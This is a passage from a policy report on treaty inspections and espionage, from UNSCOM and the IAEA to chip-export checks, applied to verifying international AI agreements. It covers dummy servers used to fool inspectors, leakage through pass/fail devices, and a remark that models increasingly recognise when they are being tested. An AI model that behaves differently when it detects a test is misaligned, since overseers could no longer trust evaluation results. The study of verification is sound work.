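The second operation used UNSCOM's camera system, which in March 1996 began sending pictures from Iraqi weapons sites to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported that the American technicians who installed and maintained the system were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the relays to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. One UNSCOM inspector said the commission had no use for that sort of information. American officials told Gellman they wanted their own access because a multinational body might not keep operating as it had. The CIA reportedly told Duelfer about the antennas, but not Butler or his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus.

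Gellman's account is detailed, but it relies on unnamed officials and classified documents. Ekeus did not believe it. He said the relay stations stood in the open, and Iraqi counter-intelligence officers took them apart so often that they would have noticed anything odd. But American spokesmen who had earlier denied planting agents in UNSCOM declined to repeat the denial. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff had also detected unexplained bursts of radio signals from the ground when American U-2 spy planes flew over. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraq repeatedly handled the rigged equipment without finding the antennas, which suggests that a host can exercise its right to examine equipment and still miss hidden devices.

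Other details remain uncertain. Vest and Madsen (1999) pointed out that press accounts hardly agreed on which agencies took part or how. The New York Times described one CIA officer setting up an automatic listening device, while Time described several military intelligence officers planting bugs.

Butler denied that his staff were spies, but after he heard about the hidden antennas, he reportedly told an associate that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers".

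Before the revelations, Iraq had already stopped inspections in August 1998 and the monitoring of its sites in October. The inspectors left in December, just before the bombing. The revelations made it much harder to send UNSCOM back, and they also let Iraq, which had hidden weapons, say that it had been right about the spies. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and in December the Security Council replaced the commission. UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002.

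### How UNSCOM's successor hired its staff

Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that a UN panel recommended in March 1999 that the inspectorate use UN employees wherever possible. The inspectorate's successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), adopted this as its general rule. Under the plan published by the United Nations (2000), the UN would pay the staff, who could not take instructions from any government. Outside specialists would complete UNMOVIC's training and then work on UN contracts. The head of the commission could accept experts paid by governments only in special circumstances.

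Iraq's oil exports funded UNMOVIC, according to its *Basic facts*, so the commission did not depend on contributions from the countries most interested in spying on Iraq. Governments could give it intelligence but could expect none in return. In 2002 a British minister told Parliament that UNMOVIC did not have to tell Britain when it hired a British citizen (Hansard 2002).

The Mail & Guardian reported that governments had still provided about half of UNMOVIC's staff, according to a representative of its head, Hans Blix. These staff may have had UN contracts, but their governments had chosen them, and many would presumably want to return to government jobs at home.

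A UN salary makes an inspector less dependent on her own government, but it doesn't stop an intelligence service from recruiting her. Such a salary also wouldn't have prevented the reported rigging of the relay stations if UNMOVIC had taken equipment from the same supplier. UNMOVIC was in Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 war, too short a time to tell whether its rules worked.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

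Iran has accused the IAEA of leaking its secrets since at least 2005. It set out its case most fully in a letter reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran complained that the agency's reports gave quantities of nuclear material to the gram and reached the press before the Board of Governors had met. More than 1,000 people could read them on a website for member states. Iran also accused a former head of safeguards, Olli Heinonen, of breaching confidentiality after he left, but it did not accuse serving inspectors of spying.

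The complaint about the press is easy to confirm. In June 2025, for example, Murphy quoted a confidential IAEA report that Reuters had seen. But such reports go to dozens of governments, any of which could leak them, so the leak doesn't show that an inspector did anything wrong.

That month Iran made a much more serious accusation. Its intelligence service said it had captured a secret Israeli archive. According to the Iranian news agency Fars, as TASS reported, the files proved that the IAEA had given Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

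The documents Iran then released were far less dramatic. They allegedly included records of meetings between Grossi, the IAEA's head, and a former Israeli envoy to the agency, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025). One was a request for an "immediate meeting" in May 2016. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador to the agency and did not become its head until December 2019, so a meeting with the envoy would have been ordinary diplomacy. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the documents, but Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and therefore not a neutral source.

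Iran probably obtained some real Israeli files. Grossi said the seized material seemed to refer to Israel's Soreq nuclear research centre, the AP reported. That does not prove Iran's claims about the agency. Iran's intelligence minister also said that the files contained personal details of Grossi and his family and that Israel had spied on the IAEA, according to Channel8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. If Israel did spy on the agency, it could have obtained Iran's letters without anyone there handing them over.

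The scientists' names could also have come from outside the agency. In 2007, the Security Council put Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who was assassinated in 2020, on a public sanctions list.

The IAEA made its own accusation in the confidential report that Murphy quoted, dated 31 May 2025. It said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Iran called this slanderous.

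Iran has continued to make such claims since the strikes on its nuclear sites. In September 2026 it said that leaks from the IAEA had helped saboteurs, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). In November Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said that Grossi was relaying information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). His quoted remarks contained no evidence, and the agency did not immediately respond. It is plausible that Israel has read the IAEA's information about Iran, but the public evidence does not show that an inspector, or Grossi, supplied it.

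### What American and Soviet inspectors looked for

When the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, the inspectors worked for the rival government, so neither side had to infiltrate the inspection teams to spy. Officials spoke openly about this before the first INF inspections in 1988. "We'll try to see what we shouldn't see", one American official told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door*. He expected the Soviets to do the same.

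American inspectors planned to note the quality of Soviet engineers, the names of programme leaders, the types of radar and any power lines too large for a base's ordinary needs. If they saw a suspicious building, analysts could monitor it by satellite and check old photographs of it, so a glimpse that meant little to an inspector could become useful later. The Americans expected Soviet inspectors to look for advanced technology, such as parts of stealth aircraft left in view at a missile plant.

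The choice of American inspectors also suggests an interest in gathering intelligence. Some had been military attachés in Moscow or members of the US Military Liaison Mission in Berlin, according to the official history *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. The mission's unstated job was to spy on Soviet forces in East Germany, as the former INF inspector Scott Ritter wrote in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*. But there was also an innocent reason to choose them, since few other American officers spoke Russian and knew Soviet equipment.

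In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie, a former attaché and the first head of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, says his teams included analysts from several government agencies. His staff briefed the teams at American bases in West Germany and Japan before inspections and debriefed them there afterwards. None of this broke the treaty. It shows that the United States was ready to collect whatever its inspectors noticed, but not how much they learned beyond what the treaty entitled them to know.

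There is less evidence about what the hosts' counter-intelligence services found. The United States took the risk seriously enough to let the FBI director choose Lajoie's deputy for counter-intelligence. Lajoie said American officials routinely went through Soviet inspectors' luggage. But there is no well-known case of a host catching an INF or START inspector with a stolen secret.

A defector said that Soviet officials on earlier visits to American aircraft plants had worn shoes with adhesive soles, which picked up metal filings from the floor and revealed the alloys in use. The story is second-hand and may be exaggerated, but rules about cameras or notebooks would not have prevented this kind of spying. Foreign visitors to the Soviet chemical weapons depot at Shikhany found fresh paint, new road surfaces and brushed ground. An American official said the hosts had done this to stop anyone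 taking samples.

### Hundreds of visits without a public scandal

Many other visits were uneventful. The two sides made more than 230 INF inspections in the first year, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Under New START, they made 328 before the pandemic stopped them in 2020, according to the US State Department. None of the New START visits led to a major public spying scandal.

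That is some evidence that the rules worked, but its strength depends on how often spying becomes public. If each of the 328 visits carried the same risk of a serious theft of secrets, and every theft became public, the absence of known cases would make a risk above about 1% per visit unlikely. If only one theft in ten became public, a risk of up to about 9% would still fit the record.

Most spying by inspectors would probably stay hidden. Spies try to avoid discovery, and a host that discovers one may prefer to watch him or feed him false information. A host that values its own inspections of the other side may also protest quietly to avoid losing them. The public learned of the reported antennas in Iraq only because American officials talked, about three years after the relay stations began working.

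The record can also make inspectors look like a greater threat to secrecy than they were. Satellites had photographed missile bases for decades before anyone inspected them. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* predicted that satellites and eavesdropping would supply the reasons for short-notice inspections. An inspector sent to check a suspicious building would then be adding detail about a site her government already knew. Nobody can separate what a visit revealed from what the inspecting side had already seen without access to both governments' intelligence files.

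Past inspections may still expose secrets later. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a host has to consider what a rival might work out from stored inspection data with better future tools. A harmless measurement from the 1990s could reveal a secret when combined with newer information, and the host would have no recent breach to investigate.

### What trial inspections found

A trial inspection avoids part of this problem, because the visitors can tell the host afterwards what they learned. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had held trial challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) includes lessons that the Foreign Office official John Walker drew from British trials at government sites.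 Britain held those trials mainly to develop ways to protect national security and intelligence secrets.

Walker's most important conclusion was that a host that prepares carefully can give some form of access to any building, however sensitive. He also advised hosts to be completely open wherever they had nothing to protect, because inspectors would then be more likely to believe them about the places where they did. Officials who did not know an answer should find it out, since a wrong answer would do more harm than a delay. But when hosts were too helpful, inspectors suspected them of steering the inspection away from something.

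These lessons come from a host government and don't include a count of the secrets that visitors discovered. "Some form of access" could mean as little as a glance through a door. The trials in all eight countries used teams of about ten. Experts at Tucker's workshop discussed an imaginary 700-acre chemical complex where the OPCW would have needed 30 inspectors, so the host would have had to supervise about three times as many people as in the trials.

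American officials ran a more direct test for a proposed agreement on biological weapons. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021) describes how a team visited a government-owned facility and tried to obtain information relevant to the ban, while the site had to give access and protect confidential business information. The visitors "gleaned limited proprietary information". This could mean that the protection mostly worked or that it failed in places. Brown, a US Commerce Department official arguing against the agreement, does not say what the information was.

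The team in the trial also found it almost impossible to show that a site had not done, was not doing and would not do illegal work. It became more suspicious of the areas it could not enter, even though the host had offered other ways to answer its questions. Managed access depends on inspectors accepting such alternatives, so this suspicion is as troubling as the leak.

In 2016, Germany invited 20 representatives of other states to spend two days at a military biodefence centre. *Increasing transparency in biodefence* (Lentzos, 2016) reports that the visitors acknowledged their hosts' cooperation had reassured them. Because Germany had chosen to invite them, the exercise tested how much a willing host could show, without testing how much a hostile visitor could steal.

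### Trade secrets and the biological weapons protocol

The American trial was part of a long argument over the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that bans these weapons but has no inspectorate. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The heads of three American associations, representing drug, biotechnology and animal health companies, objected to visits made without an accusation. They called these visits "low-threshold challenge inspections" and said they would put companies' research and business at significant risk.

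Companies have some reason to worry about biological inspections. Chemical and nuclear inspectors can often count or weigh something, such as tonnes of a listed chemical or kilograms of plutonium. Brown notes that one *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 15 minutes. At that rate, with unlimited food and space, a single cell could become a kilogram of bacteria in about 12.5 hours. Checking how much a plant has in its freezer would reveal little about what it could make by the next day, so inspectors would have to look at its equipment, records and the purpose of its research. Competitors would most like to see these same things, and even the layout of a production line can be a trade secret.

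In 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. In a statement that Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, it said the protocol would do little to deter cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Trade secrets were only one reason the protocol failed. Daley also mentions disputes over biodefence and export controls.

According to a critique from the Cato Institute, a government that was developing weapons would declare the relevant rooms and papers confidential, so the rules that protected honest companies would protect it too. Honest companies would still risk losing secrets to inspectors.

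Some groups of industry experts were more hopeful, arguing that inspectors could monitor the ban without compromising trade or defence secrets. CSIS (2004), a Washington research centre, brought together more than a dozen senior scientists and managers to plan trial inspections. The earlier American trial could not settle the disagreement because it took place at a government-owned site, where no company's own product was at risk.

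## What would an inspector see at an AI site?

Like biological inspectors, AI inspectors may have to examine methods and purposes as well as count things. From the outside, a hall of chips training a forbidden model looks much like one forecasting the weather. The agreement's restrictions determine what an inspector has to see to tell them apart.

No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI sites. The closest existing practice is the US Commerce Department's checks on exported AI chips. Researchers have described in some detail what treaty inspectors might do.

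### The secrets of an AI program

The most valuable secret is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building or training models. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that they are often "small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure". Training data is far bulkier and may include users' private messages, but a competitor might get much of the data's value from a short list of its sources and their proportions.

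Test results can be secret too. If a rival learned that a military model could break into a certain kind of software, it would know what to defend. It would also know where it was safe if it learned what the model was bad at.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the size and layout of the computing cluster matter less than weights or algorithms, because facts about who owns which chips are less useful to a competitor. An enemy could use the clusters' locations to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. That precedent is reassuring about sharing locations but less so about sharing floor plans, since a saboteur would learn more from seeing which pump cools which hall.

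Finally, a government may want to hide that it is using AI for a particular military purpose. If an army rents chips in the same building as a hospital and a bank, an inspector who came to check the bank's work could learn of the army's project from a name on a screen. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would reduce the number of secrets an inspector could discover by accident.

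### What fits in a person's memory

A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

No inspector could memorise the model's weights. Reading its trillion parameters aloud at one per second, day and night, would take about 31,700 years. But a pocket-sized drive can hold all two terabytes of them, and a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection could transfer them in about 27 minutes. A host therefore mainly has to control drives, ports and connections to protect weights from inspectors.

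One training method that is now public fits in a sentence: "Reward the model only when its final answer to a maths problem checks out, and let it reason at any length first." That takes up 113 bytes, and the weights are about 18 billion times larger. An inspector could read the sentence over an engineer's shoulder and write it down at her hotel, even if her phone and camera had been taken away.

A rival who heard that sentence would still need chips, data, engineers and many missing details, but the sentence could save the rival a long search. Scher cites an estimate that developers came up with about half of the innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips provide. Testing a leaked idea like these would take little computing power. Other ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a developer's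 most expensive knowledge may be which ideas work in both, and that can also be stated in a sentence.

The difference in size also affects devices that show inspectors only an agreed result. Baker and colleagues point out that a test that reports only "pass" or "fail" can leak very little. Each answer carries at most one bit, so leaking the weights above would take 16 trillion answers, while leaking the 113-character sentence would take only about 900. A device that protects weights well could therefore still leak a method if someone rigged the tests to extract it and could run enough of them.

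### Six tasks, from least to most revealing

| Task | What the inspector must see | What she could carry away |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and reading serial numbers | Racks, labels, inventory records and a floor map | The number and type of chips, and the layout of the building |
| Checking cabling and power | Connections between servers, electricity meters and perhaps cooling | The largest job the site could run, and weak points a saboteur could use |
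| Reading workload logs | Which chips ran, when, for how long and for whom | The size and timing of training runs, and the names of customers |
| Testing a model | Its answers to the inspector's questions | What the model can and cannot do |
| Reviewing code | Training programs and their settings | Algorithmic secrets, by memory alone |
| Rerunning a declared computation | Code, data and saved weights from part of a training run | All three, if she handles the files herself |

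This order is a judgement, and it assumes that people do the work by hand. Baker and colleagues make only one such comparison, judging declarations of who owns chips to be less sensitive than declarations of what the chips are used for. Automation could change the order. For example, rerunning a computation would be among the least revealing tasks if a sealed computer that both sides trusted did it and reported only whether the results matched.

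### Counting chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspection of exported chips could work. The company first sends its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the shipping records. At the site, inspectors count the chips, check the serial numbers on a random sample and photograph the equipment, with the time and place recorded in each picture. They also take screenshots of the inventory records.

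A random sample can be quite small. A site with 10,000 chips, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If a tenth of those are missing or fake, inspectors who check 30 at random have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them, though they might not recognise a fake.

*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (US Department of Justice, March 2026) describes an alleged scheme to get past such checks. Prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send servers containing restricted AI chips to China. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, supposedly for itself. According to the indictment, the men hid the shipments to China by filling storage sites with thousands of non-working physical replicas.

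They allegedly set up the dummies in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and later reused some for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed two men removing labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes. One defendant also pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

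One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The third man was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea supports the core of the story, but the Justice Department did not say whether the dummies fooled the Commerce Department's officer.

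An inspector who only counted boxes and checked their stickers against her list could have missed the dummies. Trying to switch one on would have exposed it, although a storage warehouse may not have enough power to run a large server. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and check the people they meet against a list of names the company sent in advance. A stronger check is to authenticate a running chip using a secret key built into its hardware.

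These checks require an inspector who knows how a working server should behave. The host has reason to worry about that expertise, because it also lets her learn more from the wiring she passes on the way to the rack. A less expert inspector would learn less about the host's secrets but would be easier to deceive.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a check that keeps inspectors out of the building. The US government would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip that had gone to another country would be hard to bring back in time. The staff who received the chips would still need the skill to recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

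### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors cannot tell what chips compute by counting them, but they can partly infer it from the cabling. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections but would not need to see any code. This makes the arrangement attractive to a host with algorithmic secrets, though it also rules out lawful work that needs many closely connected chips.

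Power readings are less informative. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate. Small jobs can also be hard to detect in a site's total power use. Training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That would be 1.5% of the load at a site drawing 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100 chips need.

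Workload logs contain more detail, and cloud companies already keep many of them for billing. Ansari lists the type of chip, the hours used, the network layout, the power draw and the network traffic. Software trained on similar measurements has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but in data centres where nobody was trying to hide the training. Even one line of a log could tell an inspector a good deal. If it showed 20,000 chips working on one job for 90 days, she could multiply to get 43 million chip-hours, a figure she could easily remember and use to estimate what the model had cost to train.

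Inspectors need access to a model to test it, but not necessarily to its weights, since they can send it questions and read its answers. They also have a secret to protect, because a host that sees the questions beforehand can prepare the model to pass. The inspectors also need to know that they are testing the model the host actually uses. Even then, a good result may mean little because, as Scher notes, models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested.

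Code review is the hardest task to reconcile with secrecy. To check whether a company has used a forbidden training method, an inspector must understand the method the company did use, which is what the company wants to hide. Covering the unusual parts of the code would defeat the purpose of the review. Scher suggests letting an AI system read the code and report only violations, but the inspectors would have to trust that it had read the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

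Rerunning a computation checks whether the host really did the training it declared. It could work like this:

1. During training, the host saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data.
2. The inspecting side picks some of the intervals at random.
3. Chips that it trusts start from the saved weights at the beginning of an interval and repeat the training.
4. The inspecting side compares the result with the copy the host saved at the end. The two should match approximately.

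Suppose the host has divided a training run into 1,000 intervals and falsified 50 of them. An inspector who reruns 20 at random has about a 65% chance of including a false one. But each rerun needs two copies of the weights, one from the start of the interval to begin from and one from the end to compare with the result. For a trillion-parameter model, 20 separate intervals could require 40 copies, or 80 terabytes, before counting the data and code. A cheating host might also be able to construct a false record that passes the comparison, so Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to need further tests.

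### Which tasks agreements would need

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and five include tamper-proof cameras. Only three include rerunning declared computations, and two of those share an author. This suggests wider agreement on sending people to look at chips than on giving them access to what the chips compute, though the comparison records only whether a proposal mentions a measure, not how much the proposal depends on it.

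How much access inspectors need depends on what states have agreed to. If states agree only on where AI chips may be, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras. If states limit the size of training runs, inspectors need to know about cabling, power and logs, and may need to rerun some of the computation. If developers must test models for dangerous abilities, inspectors need access to the models. If states ban certain kinds of research, inspectors may need access to code, training data and people.

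Scher's 28 possible measures for verifying a research ban include stationing auditors full-time inside AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator has done at American power plants since 1978. An auditor who worked in the building for a year would hear many secrets short enough to remember, whatever the rules on notebooks. The auditors might still miss forbidden experiments elsewhere. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world. A research ban would therefore expose more secrets than a limit on chips would, and leave more ways to cheat.

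Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for verification technology that does not exist yet. That would let states begin sooner, but the host would have to reveal more to inspectors. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious work. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then.

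### Where the comparison with a warhead fails

New START's inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid the design. Counting AI servers seems even easier, because the chips are commercial products that reveal little about the host's own work, and the host can turn off nearby screens.

But a cover that hides a real server's details would also hide a dummy. The main danger in a warhead count was that the host had more warheads than it declared, whereas in the Super Micro case fake servers allegedly stood in for real ones that had gone elsewhere. To show that a server is real, the host has to open it or make it compute something.

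The comparison becomes weaker when an agreement limits what chips do. A warhead has one purpose, and inspectors did not have to look inside it to know what that was. But the same chip can train a forbidden model one day and forecast the weather the next, and changing the program may take only minutes. Even if inspectors count the chips correctly at noon, they can't tell from the count what the chips were doing that morning.

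Another problem is that model weights can be copied. A host can delete them in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive in another city, whereas a warhead taken off a missile is still a physical object that has to be somewhere.

An information barrier, with its green or red light, might be a better comparison than a cover when there is an agreed number to test. For plutonium, that number could be the isotope ratio. A limit on the number of calculations used to train a model provides a similar number, but a ban on dangerous abilities does not because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, the science of testing models is still at an early stage. The two governments would have to agree on what should turn the light red before anyone could build the barrier.

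## Could foreign inspectors be cleared to examine classified AI programs?

A foreign inspector could not get an American security clearance under present rules, because clearances are for citizens. But a government can show secrets to a foreigner who has no clearance, and the United States already has a procedure for doing so with IAEA inspectors.

When a state clears someone, it decides that it can trust her with classified information, though she may still see only what her work requires. Designation, by contrast, only admits an inspector to the country and to certain sites. New START inspectors visited the other side's nuclear bases without clearance from the host, which relied on escorts and physical covers to protect its secrets.

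The American rules on clearances also separate entering a building from learning its secrets. Executive Order 12968, published in the Federal Register as *Access to Classified Information* (1995), forbids agencies to clear an employee just to let her move around a restricted area if they can reasonably keep her from seeing classified information there. A host could similarly let an uncleared inspector count chips in a classified data centre after turning off the screens. But if she needs to read secret training code, an escort can't protect it, and the host has to disclose the code, find another way to answer her question, or refuse.

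### How the United States shows secrets to IAEA inspectors

There is no well-known case of a host state giving its own clearances to an inspectorate's staff. The nearest equivalent is a regulation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civil nuclear plants. Under the NRC's *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the procedure is roughly as follows:

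1. The NRC confirms in writing that a named person represents the IAEA and may visit under an agreement with the United States.
2. The inspector presents her credentials at the plant.
3. The plant must let her see classified information that is relevant to the inspection.
4. If the NRC has authorised it, the plant may also give her copies of documents, marked for release to the IAEA.
5. For five years, the plant keeps a record of every document it released and the kinds of documents she saw.

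The regulation does not mention a clearance or a background check. The NRC establishes who the inspector is and what she needs to see, but relies on the IAEA and the government's earlier decision to accept her for any judgment of her character. The commission also checks how plants handle these releases, according to an NRC statement on the information it collects from them.

An AI treaty could copy most of this, including the record of what each inspector saw, which would help a host trace a leak. But the regulation excludes Restricted Data, the US legal category that covers nuclear weapon design. It also requires plants to withhold classified material from inspectors working under any other international agreement, unless that agreement specifically provides for access. If the government took the same approach to AI, inspectors would have no right to see classified information unless the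 treaty specifically provided for it.

The precedent is also limited. The United States voluntarily accepts IAEA inspections at civil plants, where the secrets are presumably things like how the site guards its material, whereas a classified AI program might itself be the secret that needs protecting.

### Why an inspector does not fit the clearance rules

Under Executive Order 12968, a person needs a favourable background investigation, a demonstrated need for the information, and a signed nondisclosure agreement to see classified information. They must also let investigators read their financial records, credit reports and foreign travel records while they have access and for three years afterwards. The order applies to people who work for or on behalf of an American agency, so it would not cover a foreign inspector.

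The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles clearances for defence contractors, states in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* that "Non-U.S. citizens do not qualify for a security clearance." However, a non-citizen can sometimes get a Limited Access Authorization, which covers a single project, goes no higher than Secret and ends with the project. Seeing anything outside that project counts as a compromise of classified information.

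The conditions for this authorisation are in a regulation for contractors, published by eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The foreigner must have unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently requires, and no suitable American can be readily available. Even then, the authorisation does not cover:

- Top Secret information;
- nuclear weapon data;
- codes and secure communications;
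- intelligence;
- anything the United States has not approved for release to the person's own country.

A French specialist in training large models who joined an American defence contractor might be authorised to work on one Secret project if nobody else could do the job. If she returned as an inspector, she would no longer be supporting an American contract, as the authorisation requires. A Defense Department checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways also limits the authorisation to foreigners who do not represent a foreign government "or other entity", which would exclude her whether she worked for France or for an international agency. The current regulation does not repeat that phrase, but its contract requirement has much the same effect.

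The list of exclusions would still matter if lawyers found a way round the contract. Governments want AI partly to analyse intelligence and to attack and defend computer networks, so much of what an inspector might need to examine would probably be Top Secret or intelligence information. Non-citizens also can't get the temporary access that agencies may give Americans while an investigation is under way.

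Some of these barriers are easier to change than others. A president can amend an executive order alone, and an agency can rewrite a regulation in about a year. The rules on nuclear weapon data come from an act of Congress, which only Congress can amend.

### Secrets that governments share with allies

The United States shares much classified information with foreigners who have no American clearance by releasing it to their governments. Officials first decide whether a particular secret may go to a particular country. They must generally find that the release serves American interests and that the other government will protect the information about as well as the United States does. Each government then clears its own people and vouches for them through official channels.

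NATO has a similar arrangement for its own secrets. DCSA lets a citizen of a NATO country who works for an American contractor see NATO information if her own government certifies her clearance. Her access is limited to one NATO contract.

The United States needs a separate agreement under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 to share nuclear weapon data with another country. It has had one with Britain since 1958, and the two countries have exchanged warhead design information under it since then. So American law allows foreigners to see even the most closely guarded weapon secrets if their country is a close enough ally and has something to offer in return.

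This separate regime could complicate an AI inspection. American weapons laboratories use AI in their research, and a model trained on warhead data might reproduce some of it. An inspector cleared to test that model's general abilities might need a second permission, under a different law, because the model's output could include warhead data. The host could exclude such models from inspection, but would then have to convince the other side that it had not put a forbidden program on the same machines.

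### When showing something counts as exporting it

Unclassified information may still be subject to export controls. Under the US Commerce Department's export regulations, a company that lets a foreigner inspect equipment in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code has exported it, even if the inspection takes place in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule is generally based on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and it does not apply to US permanent residents.

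The State Department's rules on military technology are stricter. They treat a disclosure to a foreign inspector as an export to every country where she holds or has held citizenship or is now a permanent resident. For example, an inspector who was once a Chinese citizen and is now a citizen only of Canada counts as both Canadian and Chinese. An AI system built to guide missiles would probably come under these rules, and a licence to show it to her would be very hard to get.

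A Limited Access Authorization does not solve this problem, because DCSA requires the contractor to obtain either an official decision that the information may be disclosed or an export licence before applying for the authorization.

The Commerce Department has a licence exception for exports to the IAEA and the OPCW for official inspections. It is specific to those two bodies, so a new AI inspectorate would need its own. The exception also doesn't override the State Department's controls. Under the Commerce Department's rules for chemical weapons inspections, a company may not reveal military technology to the inspectors without government authorisation.

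These controls' coverage of AI has changed quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful unpublished models on the control list, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Much commercial AI code can probably go to most foreigners without a licence. Still, a treaty that depended on showing code to inspectors would be fragile if one government could make that illegal by adding an item to its control list.

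### British and Chinese rules

Britain does not generally require citizenship for clearance, although it reserves some posts for its own nationals. The usual obstacle for a foreigner is the residence requirement. British vetting officers normally expect about five years in the country for Security Check clearance, which covers regular access to Secret material, and ten for Developed Vetting, which covers Top Secret. An inspector who had lived abroad for the past decade, in Vienna for example, would meet neither requirement, even if she were British.

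China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, covers cases where foreigners employed by Chinese organisations need to learn state secrets for their work, but leaves the procedure to other state rules. The 2010 version required government approval and a secrecy agreement. Like the American authorisation, this provision is meant for foreigners who work for the host, so it is of little use to an inspector sent to check on the host. There is no public sign that China has used it for an inspector.

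### Who can examine AI from outside today

Foreign officials already test unclassified American AI models before release. In late 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The companies gave access voluntarily, and the testers did not need American clearances because the models were the companies' own commercial products.

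Such tests can also reveal a little about classified systems. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for American agencies that handle classified information. A British tester who knows the public model well could make a fair guess at what the government version can do, but not at what an agency has added to it or uses it for.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, including some from a scientific panel governed by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

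At least four-fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. A full panel of 60 could therefore have at most 12 members from elsewhere. This quota is the reverse of those in arms control, because the inspecting side limits foreigners among its own experts, while the developers of the models, many of them American, have no say over nationality.

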